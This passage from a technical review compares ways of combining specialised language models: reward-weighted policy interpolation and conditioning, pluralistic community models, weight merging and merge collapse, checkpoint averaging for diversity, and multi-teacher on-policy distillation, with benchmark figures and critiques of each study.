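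θ = Σ λ_i θ_i,

where θ_i are the parameters of the policy for objective i. The method works well if the combined model scores at least as high on every reward as the same weighted average of the separate policies' scores. Rame and colleagues expect this when the policies remain close to their shared starting point.

The experiments used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, with one reward for complete summaries and another for factual ones. Varying the interpolation weight λ gave a smooth series of trade-offs, similar to those from models trained separately on different weighted sums of the rewards. Measured by the area between each series and an ideal point, where smaller is better, interpolation was slightly worse on news articles (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186). It needed only two training runs, while separate training needs one for each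 trade-off.

This range exists only while the developer keeps the separate policies. Once they average the weights at a fixed λ and discard the originals, they have a single model with a fixed trade-off between the objectives.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) also keeps policies separate, but combines their predictions instead of their weights. It trains one policy for each reward and another for behaviour to avoid, then takes a weighted sum of their scores for each token.

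### Conditioning one model on stated weights

Conditional Language Policy, a method from 2024, trains a single model on several rewards. The weight given to each reward varies during training, so that the model learns to respond to the weights a user chooses. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that injects these reward weights into the model's attention layers. Another version puts them in the prompt.

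Karouzos and Aletras's method, LambdaMix, is a successor. It freezes the original model and gives each objective its own LoRA additions, called an adapter. Each training step then has four stages:

1. Choose a balance, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness.
2. Add the adapters to the model in those proportions and generate a group of answers.
3. Score every answer on both objectives and weight the normalised scores by the same balance.
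4. Update both adapters.

Changing the balance between the objectives at the time of use changes the model's weights without more training. Karouzos and Aletras tested eleven balances on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and recorded the gap between the highest and lowest average scores.

| What varied during training | Range in helpfulness | Range in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter mixture and reward weights | 1.93 | 1.98 |
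| Adapter mixture only | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Reward weights only | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Separate adapters alone did little to keep behaviours apart. When training pushed every mixture towards the same balance of rewards, the mixtures behaved almost alike. The other conditioned methods on this model, which included an adaptation of *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, had a range in helpfulness of no more than 0.30. The method that put the weights in the prompt had the widest range.

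Keeping a range of behavior in one model didn't lower quality in this experiment. At equal weights, LambdaMix scored higher on both objectives than ten models that Karouzos and Aletras trained separately, each for a fixed balance. In one example, a user asked about manipulative marketing techniques, and with all the weight on harmlessness, the model declined and offered ethical strategies. With equal weights, it explained how advertisers create a sense of scarcity and warned against fake countdown timers.

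A wider range of accuracy isn't always better. On mathematics problems with extra instructions, a method that routes requests among separately trained adapters had a wider range than LambdaMix on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model (0.77 against 0.48), but the extra range consisted of less accurate settings. For all four models, LambdaMix covered a better set of trade-offs than interpolation and other merging methods, both on this task and on balancing helpfulness with harmlessness. The routing method did better than LambdaMix on both tasks for one model, Olmo 3 7B.

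Each experiment had only two objectives and measured how average scores change with the balance between them. A model could respond well to different weightings of the objectives but still give nearly the same answer every time at any one setting.

### Models for different communities

The values of different groups are harder to reduce to a few rewards, so *Modular Pluralism* (2024) uses six separate community models. Each is a copy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, fine-tuned on news or social media from the American left, centre or right. Each comments on the user's question, and a larger main model can then summarise all the comments, choose the one that best fits a requested viewpoint, or produce a separate distribution of answers for each community and average these distributions, weighted by population share.

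When summarising was used, responses covered 27.8% more of the relevant values than the best alternative for one main model and 50.3% more for another. Simply asking a model for diverse views often produced a rigid "on one hand, on the other" answer. The design also lets developers add a model for a neglected community without retraining the rest.

Later systems replace the separate community models. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) keeps the three ways of combining comments but has another language model write the comments as different personas. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* trains a single model with rewards for covering a set of reference views and for avoiding repetition. Without the reward for avoiding repetition, the share of distinct views fell from 97.7% to 91.4% on questions with five reference views, and the answers kept getting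 longer.

On the paper's own test, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 46.7, compared with 39.2 for a version of Modular Pluralism with a 14-billion-parameter main model. The test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, which favours the trained model. On OP-Bench, an outside benchmark, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.359, below Modular Pluralism's 0.389. However, an 8-billion-parameter model trained the same way scored 0.428.

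One model can therefore present a range of views about as well as a collection of models can. But the single model learned these views from machine-written perspectives that people had reviewed, not from the community models, so the comparison doesn't measure how much of a collection's diversity survives consolidation. A model could also list many views in one answer and still be unable to adopt a particular community's view on request.

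## Benchmark tests of merging weights

Rame and colleagues could interpolate between policies because the policies all started from one checkpoint and learned the same task under different rewards. Merging is harder when the models have learned different tasks, and benchmark tests often show large losses. Merging two checkpoints from a single training run can instead restore variety that the run had removed.

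### Averages, task vectors and TIES

Researchers call the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights a task vector. If θ_0 is the shared checkpoint and θ_i is a specialist, the task vector is τ_i = θ_i − θ_0. Uniform averaging of n specialists produces

θ_merged = θ_0 + (τ_1 + ... + τ_n) / n.

Task arithmetic replaces 1/n with a number α that the developer chooses, so the merged model can move further from the checkpoint or stay closer to it.

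Averaging weakens the specialists' changes in two ways. If only one of eight specialists changes a weight, the merged model gets an eighth of that change. If two specialists change a weight in opposite directions, the changes partly cancel. TIES, a widely used method, tries to limit both effects:

1. In each task vector, keep the largest changes and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the positive changes and the negative changes, and choose the direction with the larger total.
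3. Average only the changes in that direction and add the result, usually scaled, to the checkpoint.

Suppose three specialists change a weight by +0.5, −0.3 and +0.01. Uniform averaging gives +0.07. TIES discards the +0.01 as too small, keeps only the positive direction and gives +0.5 before scaling, so the merged weight includes none of the second specialist's change.

A shared checkpoint keeps the models' units matched. It also tends to give them linear mode connectivity, meaning the loss stays low along the straight line between two models' weights. Without this property, averaging two good models could produce a bad one.

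Checkpoints from the end of one training run are the easiest to merge because their weights are close together. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) found that averaging the last six pretraining checkpoints of A.X K2, a large language model, consistently produced a better model than any of the six. Some difference between the checkpoints seems to help. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) compared averages of twelve checkpoints from one run with averages of six from each of two runs, and the two-run averages did better at every comparable amount of training.

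### When merged specialists collapse

*An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) tested many combinations of tasks. It measured the merging loss on each task, which is the percentage fall from the specialist model's score to the merged model's.

One set of tests used eight language tasks from the GLUE benchmark and eight base models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. For each base model, one specialist was trained per task, and all eight specialists were then merged. The merging methods were uniform averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE (which deletes a random share of each task vector and scales up the rest) and SLERP (which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line). The other set used 25 random groups of eight, drawn from 64 public LoRA specialists built on Mistral-7B. Each group was merged with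 uniform averaging, task arithmetic and TIES.

In two thirds of the 25 groups, performance on the worst task fell by more than 30%. Only one group stayed within 10% of the specialists. On GLUE, uniform averaging reduced performance by an average of 14% to 29%, depending on the base model.

The damage was uneven across the tasks in these averages. With Qwen2.5-14B, uniform averaging reduced accuracy at judging whether a film review is positive only slightly, from 97.1% to 95.1%. On WNLI, a yes-or-no test that depends on what a pronoun refers to, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 12.7%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the merged model must have been choosing the wrong answer systematically or failing to answer in the required form.

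In a statistical test, Cao and colleagues found a strong effect of task and no significant effect of merging method. Their conclusion that collapse depends on the tasks and not on the method is too strong, because with Llama3.1-8B, DARE lost 66% on average and uniform averaging lost 22%. Still, none of the methods prevented large losses on WNLI for any of the three Qwen2.5 models whose task scores they list.

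Their theoretical explanation concerns hidden states, the internal representations that a network computes for an input. Run every specialist on the same inputs, and let Δ² be the mean squared distance between the hidden states of the two that differ most. Any merged model must then differ from at least one specialist by Δ²/4 or more, for the same reason that no point can be closer than half the distance to both ends of a line. The theorem also states that some weighted average of the specialists keeps the largest difference to

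Δ² · d / (2(d + 1)),

where d is the number of dimensions in the hidden state. For large networks this is close to Δ²/2.

The theorem limits how similar the hidden states can be, which doesn't directly limit accuracy. It also assumes that every weighted average of the specialists has a low training loss, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse. The experimental evidence for the role of hidden states is better. Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of their Qwen2.5-3B specialists and found that pairs with more similar hidden states lost less performance. The correlation was significant for every merging method except DARE. Four measures of conflict between the task vectors showed no significant correlation. In one group of LoRA specialists, replacing the collapsed task with a more compatible one reduced the worst loss from 71% to 18% with one replacement and 19% with another.

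### Predicting and repairing a collapse

Measures based on weights can predict a collapse if they account for the size of the changes. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) defines interference at a weight as the variance of the specialists' changes. If two specialists change a weight by +3 and −1, the mean is 1 and the interference is 4. If both changes double, the interference rises to 16, although their directions stay the same. The four measures that failed for Cao and colleagues may have failed because they were ratios or angles, which don't change when all the task vectors grow by the same factor.

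For K specialists with average interference I, Lee and colleagues compute the score

c · √(I / K),

where c is the number by which the developer multiplies the average task vector. They tested it on 22 merges from four model families. Seven were destructive, meaning that the merged model fell far below the base model, and the other 15 ended within a point of the base or above it. The score exceeded a fixed threshold for five of the destructive merges and none of the harmless ones. Lee and colleagues also predicted the outcomes of 14 merges before evaluating them and got 12 right. Both misses were destructive merges with low scores. Disagreement about the direction of change, which TIES is meant to resolve, was a misleading guide, because it tended to be greater in the harmless merges.

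The proportion of harmless merges looks much higher than in Cao and colleagues' study, which compared each merged model with the specialists. But Lee and colleagues compared it with the base model, so a merge can count as harmless in their study even if it has lost everything the specialists learned.

The same problem affects PRISM, the repair Lee and colleagues propose. PRISM averages the task vectors, then removes every change smaller than a threshold set by the layer's interference and shrinks the rest. The table shows accuracy after merging a mathematics specialist and a code specialist built on Qwen2.5-7B.

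| Model | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Code (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 53.6% | 34.1% |
| Code specialist | 41.4% | 59.8% |
| Task arithmetic | 5.8% | 13.4% |
| TIES | 24.6% | 17.7% |
| PRISM | 30.2% | 51.2% |

PRISM avoided the collapse, but its merged model was far worse at mathematics than either specialist. PRISM kept about 0.1% of the weight changes, and together these were 2.2% as large as the plain average's changes. When Lee and colleagues shrank all of the plain average's changes to the same combined size, without selecting any, the model did just as well on six general benchmarks (68.1%, against 67.8% for PRISM and 68.0% for the base model). PRISM therefore avoided the collapse mostly by bringing the weights back close to the base model's, though it had a small advantage in coding, where it scored one to three points above the base model.

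Better specialists can also be harder to merge. Lee and colleagues trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts. At a fixed learning rate, the interference score grew roughly with the square root of the amount of training. Further training at a higher rate improved each specialist in its own domain but raised the pair's interference score above the threshold. Averaging their weights then produced a model that scored 20 points below the base model.

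### Merging an early checkpoint with a late one

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) used merging to restore coverage. They fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, for ten epochs on 30,000 reworded mathematics problems. Pass@1 kept rising, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell.

They sampled 100 of Gemma's solutions to each GSM8K question at different stages of fine-tuning to see what was narrowing. As fine-tuning went on, the solutions contained fewer distinct answers and fewer distinct sequences of arithmetic operations. A solution's sequence of operations reflects its method better than its format does, so this is fairly direct evidence that the model was settling on one way of solving each problem.

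They then averaged the latest checkpoint with the one from the end of the first epoch, in equal parts. The averaged model recovered almost all of the lost pass@k and had a higher pass@1. When a majority vote or a reward model chose among many sampled answers on MATH500, the averaged Gemma model did 5–7% better than the final checkpoint. Raising the sampling temperature of the final checkpoint also increased pass@k, but never to the level of the averaged model.

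Dang and colleagues explain this with an inequality. Let ρ be the probability that the model solves a given problem in one attempt. Then, averaged over problems,

pass@k ≤ 1 − [(mean of (1 − ρ))² + variance of ρ]^(k/2).

They call the first term in the square brackets bias and the second variance. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another solves one problem 90% of the time and the other 10%. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. The first model has a variance of 0 and a pass@4 of 0.94. The second has a variance of 0.16, which limits its pass@4 to 0.83, and its actual pass@4 is 0.67.

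Fine-tuning lowered the bias but raised the variance, because the model became nearly certain of one answer to each problem, right or wrong. A higher temperature lowered the variance but raised the bias, because more samples were poor. Averaging the checkpoints lowered both. However, the variance is only an indirect sign of variety, because it would also be high if some problems in the set were much harder than others. The counts of distinct operations come from the fine-tuned checkpoints, so the evidence that averaging restores different methods comes from pass@k.

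The effect was subtler in a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Pass@k on the AIME 2024 problems kept rising during this training, but more slowly after the third epoch. Merging the third-epoch checkpoint with the final one again improved both pass@1 and pass@k, though the test has only 30 problems.

Averaged checkpoints were also better starting points for reinforcement learning, reaching a higher pass@1 with less data than either an early or a late checkpoint. Dang and colleagues offer a reason. In a simplified setting with several equally good options and one bad one, they prove that the common algorithms REINFORCE and GRPO eventually settle on a single good option without a KL penalty. With the penalty, REINFORCE can preserve the starting variety but can't add to it, which fits the formula for the optimum of a penalised reward.

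Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, show that a developer could easily miss a loss of variety during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on mathematics and compared the checkpoints from epochs 3 and 10. Accuracy on GSM8K was almost the same, at 75.6% and 76.4%, but the later checkpoint's perplexity on the reference solutions was about 4.5 times as high, meaning that it assigned them much lower probability. It had memorised particular solutions and gave little probability to other valid ones. It also generated less varied answers and scored about two points lower on unfamiliar mathematics benchmarks. Merging checkpoints reduced these effects.

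*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) notes that merging a finished model with its pretrained version increases diversity but can lower quality. The paper's own method resets only one block of layers to the pretrained weights, which also increases diversity without further training.

### Merging a direct model with a thinking model

Some developers release two versions of a model, one that answers directly and one that first writes a long thinking section. A developer can interpolate between them, as Rame and colleagues did between policies, with a weight of λ on the thinking model and 1 − λ on the direct one. The merged model could keep both styles or have a single style between them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this with the two versions of Qwen3-4B in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*. The table gives their results on AIME 2025, with 64 answers to each problem.

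| Weight λ of the thinking model | Answers with a thinking section | Mean accuracy | Pass@64 | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 46.6% | 76.7% | 15,097 |
| 0.2 | 0.0% | 52.2% | 86.7% | 16,794 |
| 0.4 | 1.4% | 55.8% | 90.0% | 12,448 |
| 0.5 | 59.6% | 62.5% | 90.0% | 11,189 |
| 0.6 | 100.0% | 71.0% | 90.0% | 12,681 |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 80.5% | 93.3% | 17,574 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 80.4% | 90.0% | 22,813 |

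Direct answers and answers with a thinking section are both common only when λ is near 0.5. At 0.4, nearly every answer is direct, and at 0.6, every answer has a thinking section. Merging also changes the styles themselves. At 0.6, the answers are just over half as long as the original thinking model's. At 0.2, the merged model never writes a thinking section, yet its pass@64 is ten points higher than the direct model's.

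Having both modes didn't by itself improve performance. On an instruction-following test, the direct model scored 83.5%, while the model scored 68.8% at λ = 0.5 and 85.9% at λ = 0.6.

*The Thinking Spectrum* (Lan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studied the same pair and a 30-billion-parameter pair. None of the interpolated models collapsed, although the team had expected trouble because the two 4B versions were more than ten times as far apart, relative to the size of their weights, as pairs that others had merged successfully. Accuracy and length changed slowly at first, then rose abruptly between λ = 0.6 and 0.7. In the 4B model, the switch to thinking sections thus comes slightly before the sharpest rise in accuracy. Tests at steps of 0.01 between 0.6 and 0.7 showed that the rise came later on harder benchmarks. For the larger pair, most of the gain on AIME 2024 came between 0.60 and 0.63,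 while significant improvement on HMMT, a harder competition, began only around 0.69.

Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, describe the transition as smooth because the model's hidden states move steadily from one version's to the other's as λ increases. Behaviour can still change abruptly, since a small shift in the hidden states can change how the model begins an answer. In their tests of Qwen3-4B, no answers had a thinking section at λ = 0.3 and nearly all did at 0.7.

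At λ = 0.5, the model wrote a thinking section more often for easy questions than for hard ones, which is unhelpful. It did so in 83% of its answers to GSM8K questions but only about half of its answers to the harder AIME problems. With a different pair of 7-billion-parameter models, the shares were 71% on GSM8K and 0% on AIME. These benchmark-wide averages don't show whether the model would sometimes include a thinking section and sometimes omit it when answering the same question repeatedly.

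Yang and colleagues got more useful specialisation by choosing λ separately for each question. With their best selector, Qwen3-4B wrote a thinking section for 25% of GSM8K answers and more than 90% of AIME answers. Average accuracy over five mathematics tests was 91.6%, compared with 88.2% for the thinking model and 89.9% for a fixed λ of 0.7. However, this method doesn't consolidate the two original models into one, because the developer must keep both and use the selector to choose λ.

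A single merged model may need more training to keep its modes separate. Lan and colleagues found answers that mixed the two styles or contained stray markers from the thinking section. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) calls the same fault "mode confusion" and describes training the merged model further on examples of both modes to correct it.

### Why merging narrows some models and widens others

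Models specialized for different tasks have moved away from their shared checkpoint in different directions. Averaging their weights weakens each model's changes and adds interference from the others' changes. An early and a late checkpoint lie on one training path, so averaging them undoes part of the later training, including some of the narrowing. Lan and colleagues suggest that direct and thinking models also behave like two points on such a path, although the developers of Qwen3 did not make either model by further training the other.

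In Dang and colleagues' tests, the best weight averages had a higher pass@1 than the last checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the earliest one. Stopping training early did not achieve both, so averaging must do more than move the model back along its training path. But the variety it restored had already been present earlier in the same run, so the result is not evidence that merging different models combines their ways of reasoning.

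Most merging benchmarks couldn't detect such a combination, because they measure accuracy on each task, not variety among answers to the same input. Cao and colleagues measured classification accuracy or overlap with a reference text. For mathematics and code, Lee and colleagues generated one answer per problem, always choosing the most likely token. To find out whether different methods survive, researchers would have to merge specialists that solve the same problems in different ways, then count the methods over repeated samples. The merges of direct and thinking models come closest to this, and the two styles coexisted only in a narrow range of weights.

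## Benchmark tests of distilling domain specialists into one model

Weight merging combines specialists without checking how the resulting model behaves. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation trains one student on its own responses, with the specialists as teachers. In benchmark tests, the student usually keeps more of the specialists' skill than a merged model does, though how much more depends on how far the specialists have moved from the student.

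### How the method works

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the version that Xiaomi used for MiMo-V2-Flash:

1. Fine-tune a base model on examples from every domain to produce a shared checkpoint.
2. Copy the checkpoint once per domain, train each copy by reinforcement learning on that domain alone, and freeze the results as teachers.
3. Start the student from the same checkpoint and let it answer a mixed batch of prompts. Send each response to the teacher for its domain, reduce the reverse KL to that teacher at every token, and repeat.

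The simplest implementation uses only the token the student wrote and gives it a reward of ln(teacher's probability / student's probability). If the student gave the token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.25, the reward is −0.69 and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gave it 0.75, the reward is +0.41 and the token becomes more likely. Other implementations compare the two models' probabilities for the most likely tokens or for the whole vocabulary. All of them give feedback on every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning often gives one reward for a whole response.

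Ma and colleagues compared the method with several alternatives on Qwen3-30B-A3B, using specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. For each domain, they computed the share of the specialist's gain that the single model kept, then averaged the three shares.

| Method | Average share of the specialists' gain |
|---|---|
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 33% |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 78% |
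| Fine-tuning on the specialists' responses | 82% |
| Task arithmetic | 86% |
| Joint reinforcement learning on all domains | 88% |
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 94% |

The distilled student kept between 91% and 95% of the gain in every domain. Training on one domain after another kept 98% of the gain in instruction following but only 57% in mathematics, where accuracy fell while the model was learning software engineering.

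Ma and colleagues also call the method sample-efficient, because the student reached its teachers' level in each of two domains within about 25,000 to 30,000 samples, while joint reinforcement learning needed 150,000 or more. This comparison leaves out the 150,000 to 175,000 responses used to train each teacher. The clearer advantage is organisational, since separate teams can train the specialists in parallel, and a failed run in one domain doesn't force the others to restart.

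With the 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash, the student matched or beat its teachers on five of seven benchmarks. Its largest shortfall was 2.2 points, on an instruction-following test.

Other developers have adopted the method, including DeepSeek for DeepSeek-V4. *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has nine teachers, which differ in domain and reasoning effort, and that Agents-A1 has six. According to Liang and colleagues, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra also uses an earlier checkpoint of the student to teach areas that no specialist covers. These examples show that the method works well enough for developers to use it in large models, but they are weaker evidence about why it works. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) keeps industrial reports separate from controlled research for this reason.

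### Specialists far from their shared checkpoint

Most controlled studies produce specialists with reinforcement learning alone, which tends to keep them close to the checkpoint they started from. Liang and colleagues used specialists that had moved further away through large-scale supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. They measured the distance by taking the student's 32 most likely tokens at each point in its own text and calculating how many were also in the specialist's top 32. The overlap ranged from 85.5% for the perception specialist to 68.8% for the general reasoning specialist.

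Methods that work well on closely related specialists did badly here.

| Method | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' correct responses | 10.7% |
| Averaging weights | 24.1% |
| Plain multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 30.0% |
| TIES | 42.3% |
| Best earlier method (IM-MOPD) | 79.8% |
| New recipe, before refinement | 91.3% |
| New recipe, complete | 97.0% |

Plain distillation and the complete recipe differ by 67 percentage points in recovery but only 2.4 points in average benchmark score, because the specialists' average gain was small.

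To find out which parts of the recipe mattered, Liang and colleagues changed them one at a time, without the final refinement.

| Change | Fall in recovery (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Start from the shared checkpoint instead of a merged model | 19.9 |
| Choose training queries at random | 13.9 |
| Don't repeat queries the student failed | 6.0 |
| Average the loss over all tokens | 30.6 |
| Remove the extra teacher that limits drift | 30.5 |
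| Score only the token the student wrote | 18.7 |
| Use forward KL instead of reverse KL | 46.7 |

The merged model is the plain average of the checkpoint and all six specialists. It performs poorly by itself, but its predictions overlap more with every specialist's, so the teachers' feedback is easier to use.

The training queries are mostly ones that a specialist answered correctly and the checkpoint did not. Random queries produced a lower training loss and a higher overlap with the teachers but a worse student, so training loss was a misleading measure of progress. The student and teachers probably already agreed on most of the random queries, so the student had little to learn from them.

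Averaging the loss over all tokens gives more weight to domains with long responses. Average response length ranged from 1,100 tokens for perception to 5,500 for general reasoning. The recipe weights each domain equally instead. Extra weight didn't reliably help a domain. The agentic business tasks had the largest share of the loss under token averaging, but the student still ended below its starting score on them.

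The extra teacher is a frozen copy of the merged model. It supervises queries that the original checkpoint could already solve, which keeps the student from drifting too far while it learns from the specialists.

Forward KL reduced accuracy the most. It also raised the student's entropy, as expected from Zucchet and Linderman's results. The divergence that best recovered the specialists' scores tends to narrow a student's predictions, which is a concern for diversity. Liang and colleagues compared only accuracy, so it is unclear whether the forward KL student kept more alternative solutions or just produced more noise.

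After the main training, the student still lagged behind the general reasoning specialist, scoring 73.3% on one set of olympiad problems compared with the specialist's 85.0%. The refinement stage averaged the two models' weights and then distilled for ten more updates, which raised the student's score to 82.6%. But averaging also moved the student away from the domain reasoning specialist, so those updates had to distill from that specialist again. When Liang and colleagues left it out, total recovery dropped to 85.0%, lower than before the refinement, so the specialists' skills were still competing for the same weights late in training.

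Perception also raises the headline figure of 97.0%, because the student gained about 1.5 times as much as the specialist there. In the other five domains, it kept between 84% and 97% of the specialist's gain. If perception were capped at 100% of the specialist's gain, the total would be about 91%.

Most of the benchmarks in this industrial test are internal to Kuaishou, the company that developed the recipe, so outsiders can't repeat the test. A second test used public models, data and benchmarks, with five specialists built on Qwen3-4B. The recipe recovered 97.5% of the specialists' gain, compared with 94.1% for IM-MOPD and 71.0% for plain distillation. The specialists gained 27 points on average, much more than in the industrial test, so a high recovery rate is more meaningful here. However, the recipe still beat IM-MOPD by only 0.9 points.

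### How much merging contributes

In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) put even more emphasis on the starting point. They built five specialists from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that handles images and text. They tested them on 19 benchmarks covering science and mathematics, general questions about images, documents, computer interfaces and spatial understanding.

| Model | Average score |
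|---|---|
| Base model | 58.1 |
| Base model after 50 updates of distillation | 66.5 |
| Base model after 200 updates | 67.7 |
| Uniform merge of the specialists | 67.6 |
| Uniform merge after 50 updates | 69.8 |
| Best specialist in each domain | 70.9 |

Without any training, the merged model performed as well as the base model did after 200 updates. Merging plus 50 updates closed 92% of the gap between the base model and the best specialists.

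Merging alone closed 74% of that gap, far more than the 24.1% in Liang and colleagues' industrial test. One reason is that two of the five specialists were generalists, because their training had included data from all the domains. The document specialist scored 68.4 by itself, slightly more than the merge. However, the advantage of a merged start doesn't depend entirely on these two models. In a second test with four narrow specialists, after 100 updates, a student that started from the merge was 1.4 points ahead of one that started from the best specialist.

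The spatial tasks are the best example of specialists' strengths combining within one domain. The spatial specialist was best at locating objects from a description, but two other specialists beat it on other spatial benchmarks. The merged model kept much of their advantage, and distillation then made it better at locating objects. The final student averaged 57.1 on spatial tasks, compared with 56.0 for the spatial specialist. A student can therefore outperform the one teacher assigned to a domain if merging has already given it useful skills from the other specialists.

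The two studies found different effects from the same training choices. Chang and colleagues averaged the loss over all tokens without any apparent harm, and forward KL lowered their scores by only 0.4 points. In Liang and colleagues' industrial test, token averaging lowered benchmark scores by about 1.1 points and forward KL by about 1.7. Both studies started from a merged model, so the starting point can't explain the difference. The specialists' distance from the student or the lengths of their responses might explain it, but neither study varied these separately.

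### Teachers from a different origin

Ma and colleagues tested whether a stronger teacher gives better results even when it doesn't come from the student's checkpoint. They replaced only their mathematics teacher with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and more capable model.

| Mathematics teacher | Tokens scored | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (student before distillation) | – | 45.4% | 54.5% |
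| Specialist from the student's checkpoint | The one written | 51.5% | 65.3% |
| Specialist from the student's checkpoint | Teacher's top 64 | 51.8% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | The one written | 45.6% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Teacher's top 64 | 0.9% | 0.4% |

The stronger teacher produced a weaker student than the original teacher did. In the run that scored only the written token, the student's entropy fell from 0.30 to 0.21, whereas with the original teacher it stayed near 0.30. In the other run, training became unstable and collapsed after about 18 steps.

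At the start of training, the KL between the student and the outside teacher was about 0.19, compared with 0.04 for the specialist. The outside teacher gave low probabilities to much of what the student wrote, so most of the rewards were negative. Zhang points out that negative rewards make a token less likely without indicating what should replace it. Ma and colleagues describe the student as narrowing towards a single mode. The fall in per-token entropy is consistent with this but doesn't establish that the student lost any of its methods for solving problems.

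The replacement teacher also differed from the original in size and training, so this test can't isolate the effect of origin. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Composing What Each Teacher Learned*, separate it more directly. They split the difference between a teacher and the student's starting model into two parts:

teacher − student's start = (teacher − teacher's base) + (teacher's base − student's start).

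Each term stands for a model's logits. The first part is what the teacher learned during its specialist training, and the second is what it inherited from its base model. With a 7-billion-parameter mathematics teacher and a 1.5-billion-parameter student, the inherited part initially had more influence on training. Averaged over the run, the gradient from the inherited part was about twice as large as the gradient from the learned part.

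Subtracting the inherited part helped the student learn faster. Its average mathematics score reached 47.9% after 100 steps, while the best score with the ordinary target was 46.5%, after 195 steps. Ordinary distillation from this teacher still worked, so a different origin doesn't always destabilise training. The teacher's base was from the same model family as the student, which probably made the two more similar than in Ma and colleagues' test.

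The correction also had little effect in the usual arrangement, where each prompt has one teacher and every batch mixes the domains, raising the average over five benchmarks by 0.6 points. It had a larger effect when the student finished one domain before starting the next.

### Whether the teachers conflict

If one student learns less from several specialists than separate students learn from one each, the specialists' training signals may conflict. Gao and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with specialists in mathematics, code and instruction following, trained from the same checkpoint of SmolLM3-3B. Separate students with one teacher each together recovered 88.0% of the specialists' gain, while a single student with all three teachers recovered 35.6%.

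All three teachers scored every token the student wrote, and the disagreement on a token was the highest log-probability minus the lowest. The average was 0.126 nats, so the highest probability was typically about 13% above the lowest. Only 0.62% of tokens had a disagreement above 1 nat, where the highest probability is more than 2.7 times the lowest. Removing the tokens with the most disagreement from training made the student worse, and so did replacing the assigned teacher with an average of all three on tokens where they roughly agreed.

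Gao and colleagues concluded that the main problem was the uneven distribution of training across domains, not conflict. Instruction following supplied 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens in the loss, because its responses averaged 409 tokens while those for mathematics and code averaged about 10,500. Weighting the domains more evenly and making two other corrections raised recovery to 83.4%. Some of that increase came from different batch settings, which alone raised recovery with plain distillation to about 54%.

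Tian, Liu and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (October 2026), using teachers for mathematics, code and medicine. The table gives average accuracy for a student built on Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Mathematics | Code | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 15.4% | 53.0% | 41.0% |
| Separate student for each teacher | 44.3% | 60.9% | 47.9% |
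| Mathematics and code together | 46.1% | 61.2% | – |
| Mathematics and medicine together | 46.0% | – | 39.5% |
| Code and medicine together | – | 60.5% | 40.8% |
| All three, plain distillation | 47.0% | 61.3% | 41.0% |
| All three, with ROAD MOPD | 47.3% | 62.9% | 48.5% |

Mathematics and code were compatible, but when either was combined with medicine, the student learned nothing from the medical teacher. In both medical pairings, the two domains' updates pointed in opposing directions in a large share of the network's layers, and that share grew during training.

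ROAD MOPD, the paper's remedy, also has the other teachers score the student's response. It gives less weight to tokens where the teachers favour opposite corrections and removes part of any update that conflicts with another teacher's. The recovery in medicine supports the idea that conflicting updates caused the loss.

Both findings can be true, because small differences between the teachers' token probabilities can still produce opposing updates. Suppose one teacher gives a token a probability of 0.50, another gives it 0.52, and the student gives it 0.51. The teachers' log-probabilities differ by only 0.04 nats, but the first teacher pushes the student's probability down and the second pushes it up. As the student gets closer to its teachers, its probabilities will fall between theirs more often.

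In *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, Lin, Long and colleagues (2026) observed this effect with a mathematics teacher and a code teacher. In one run, they updated the student only on tokens where both teachers pushed it the same way, which excluded more than 90% of tokens by late in training. When they instead excluded a token only if the other teacher pushed the opposite way by more than 0.8 nats, the student did better than with plain distillation on nearly every benchmark, so most conflicts in direction were too small to matter.

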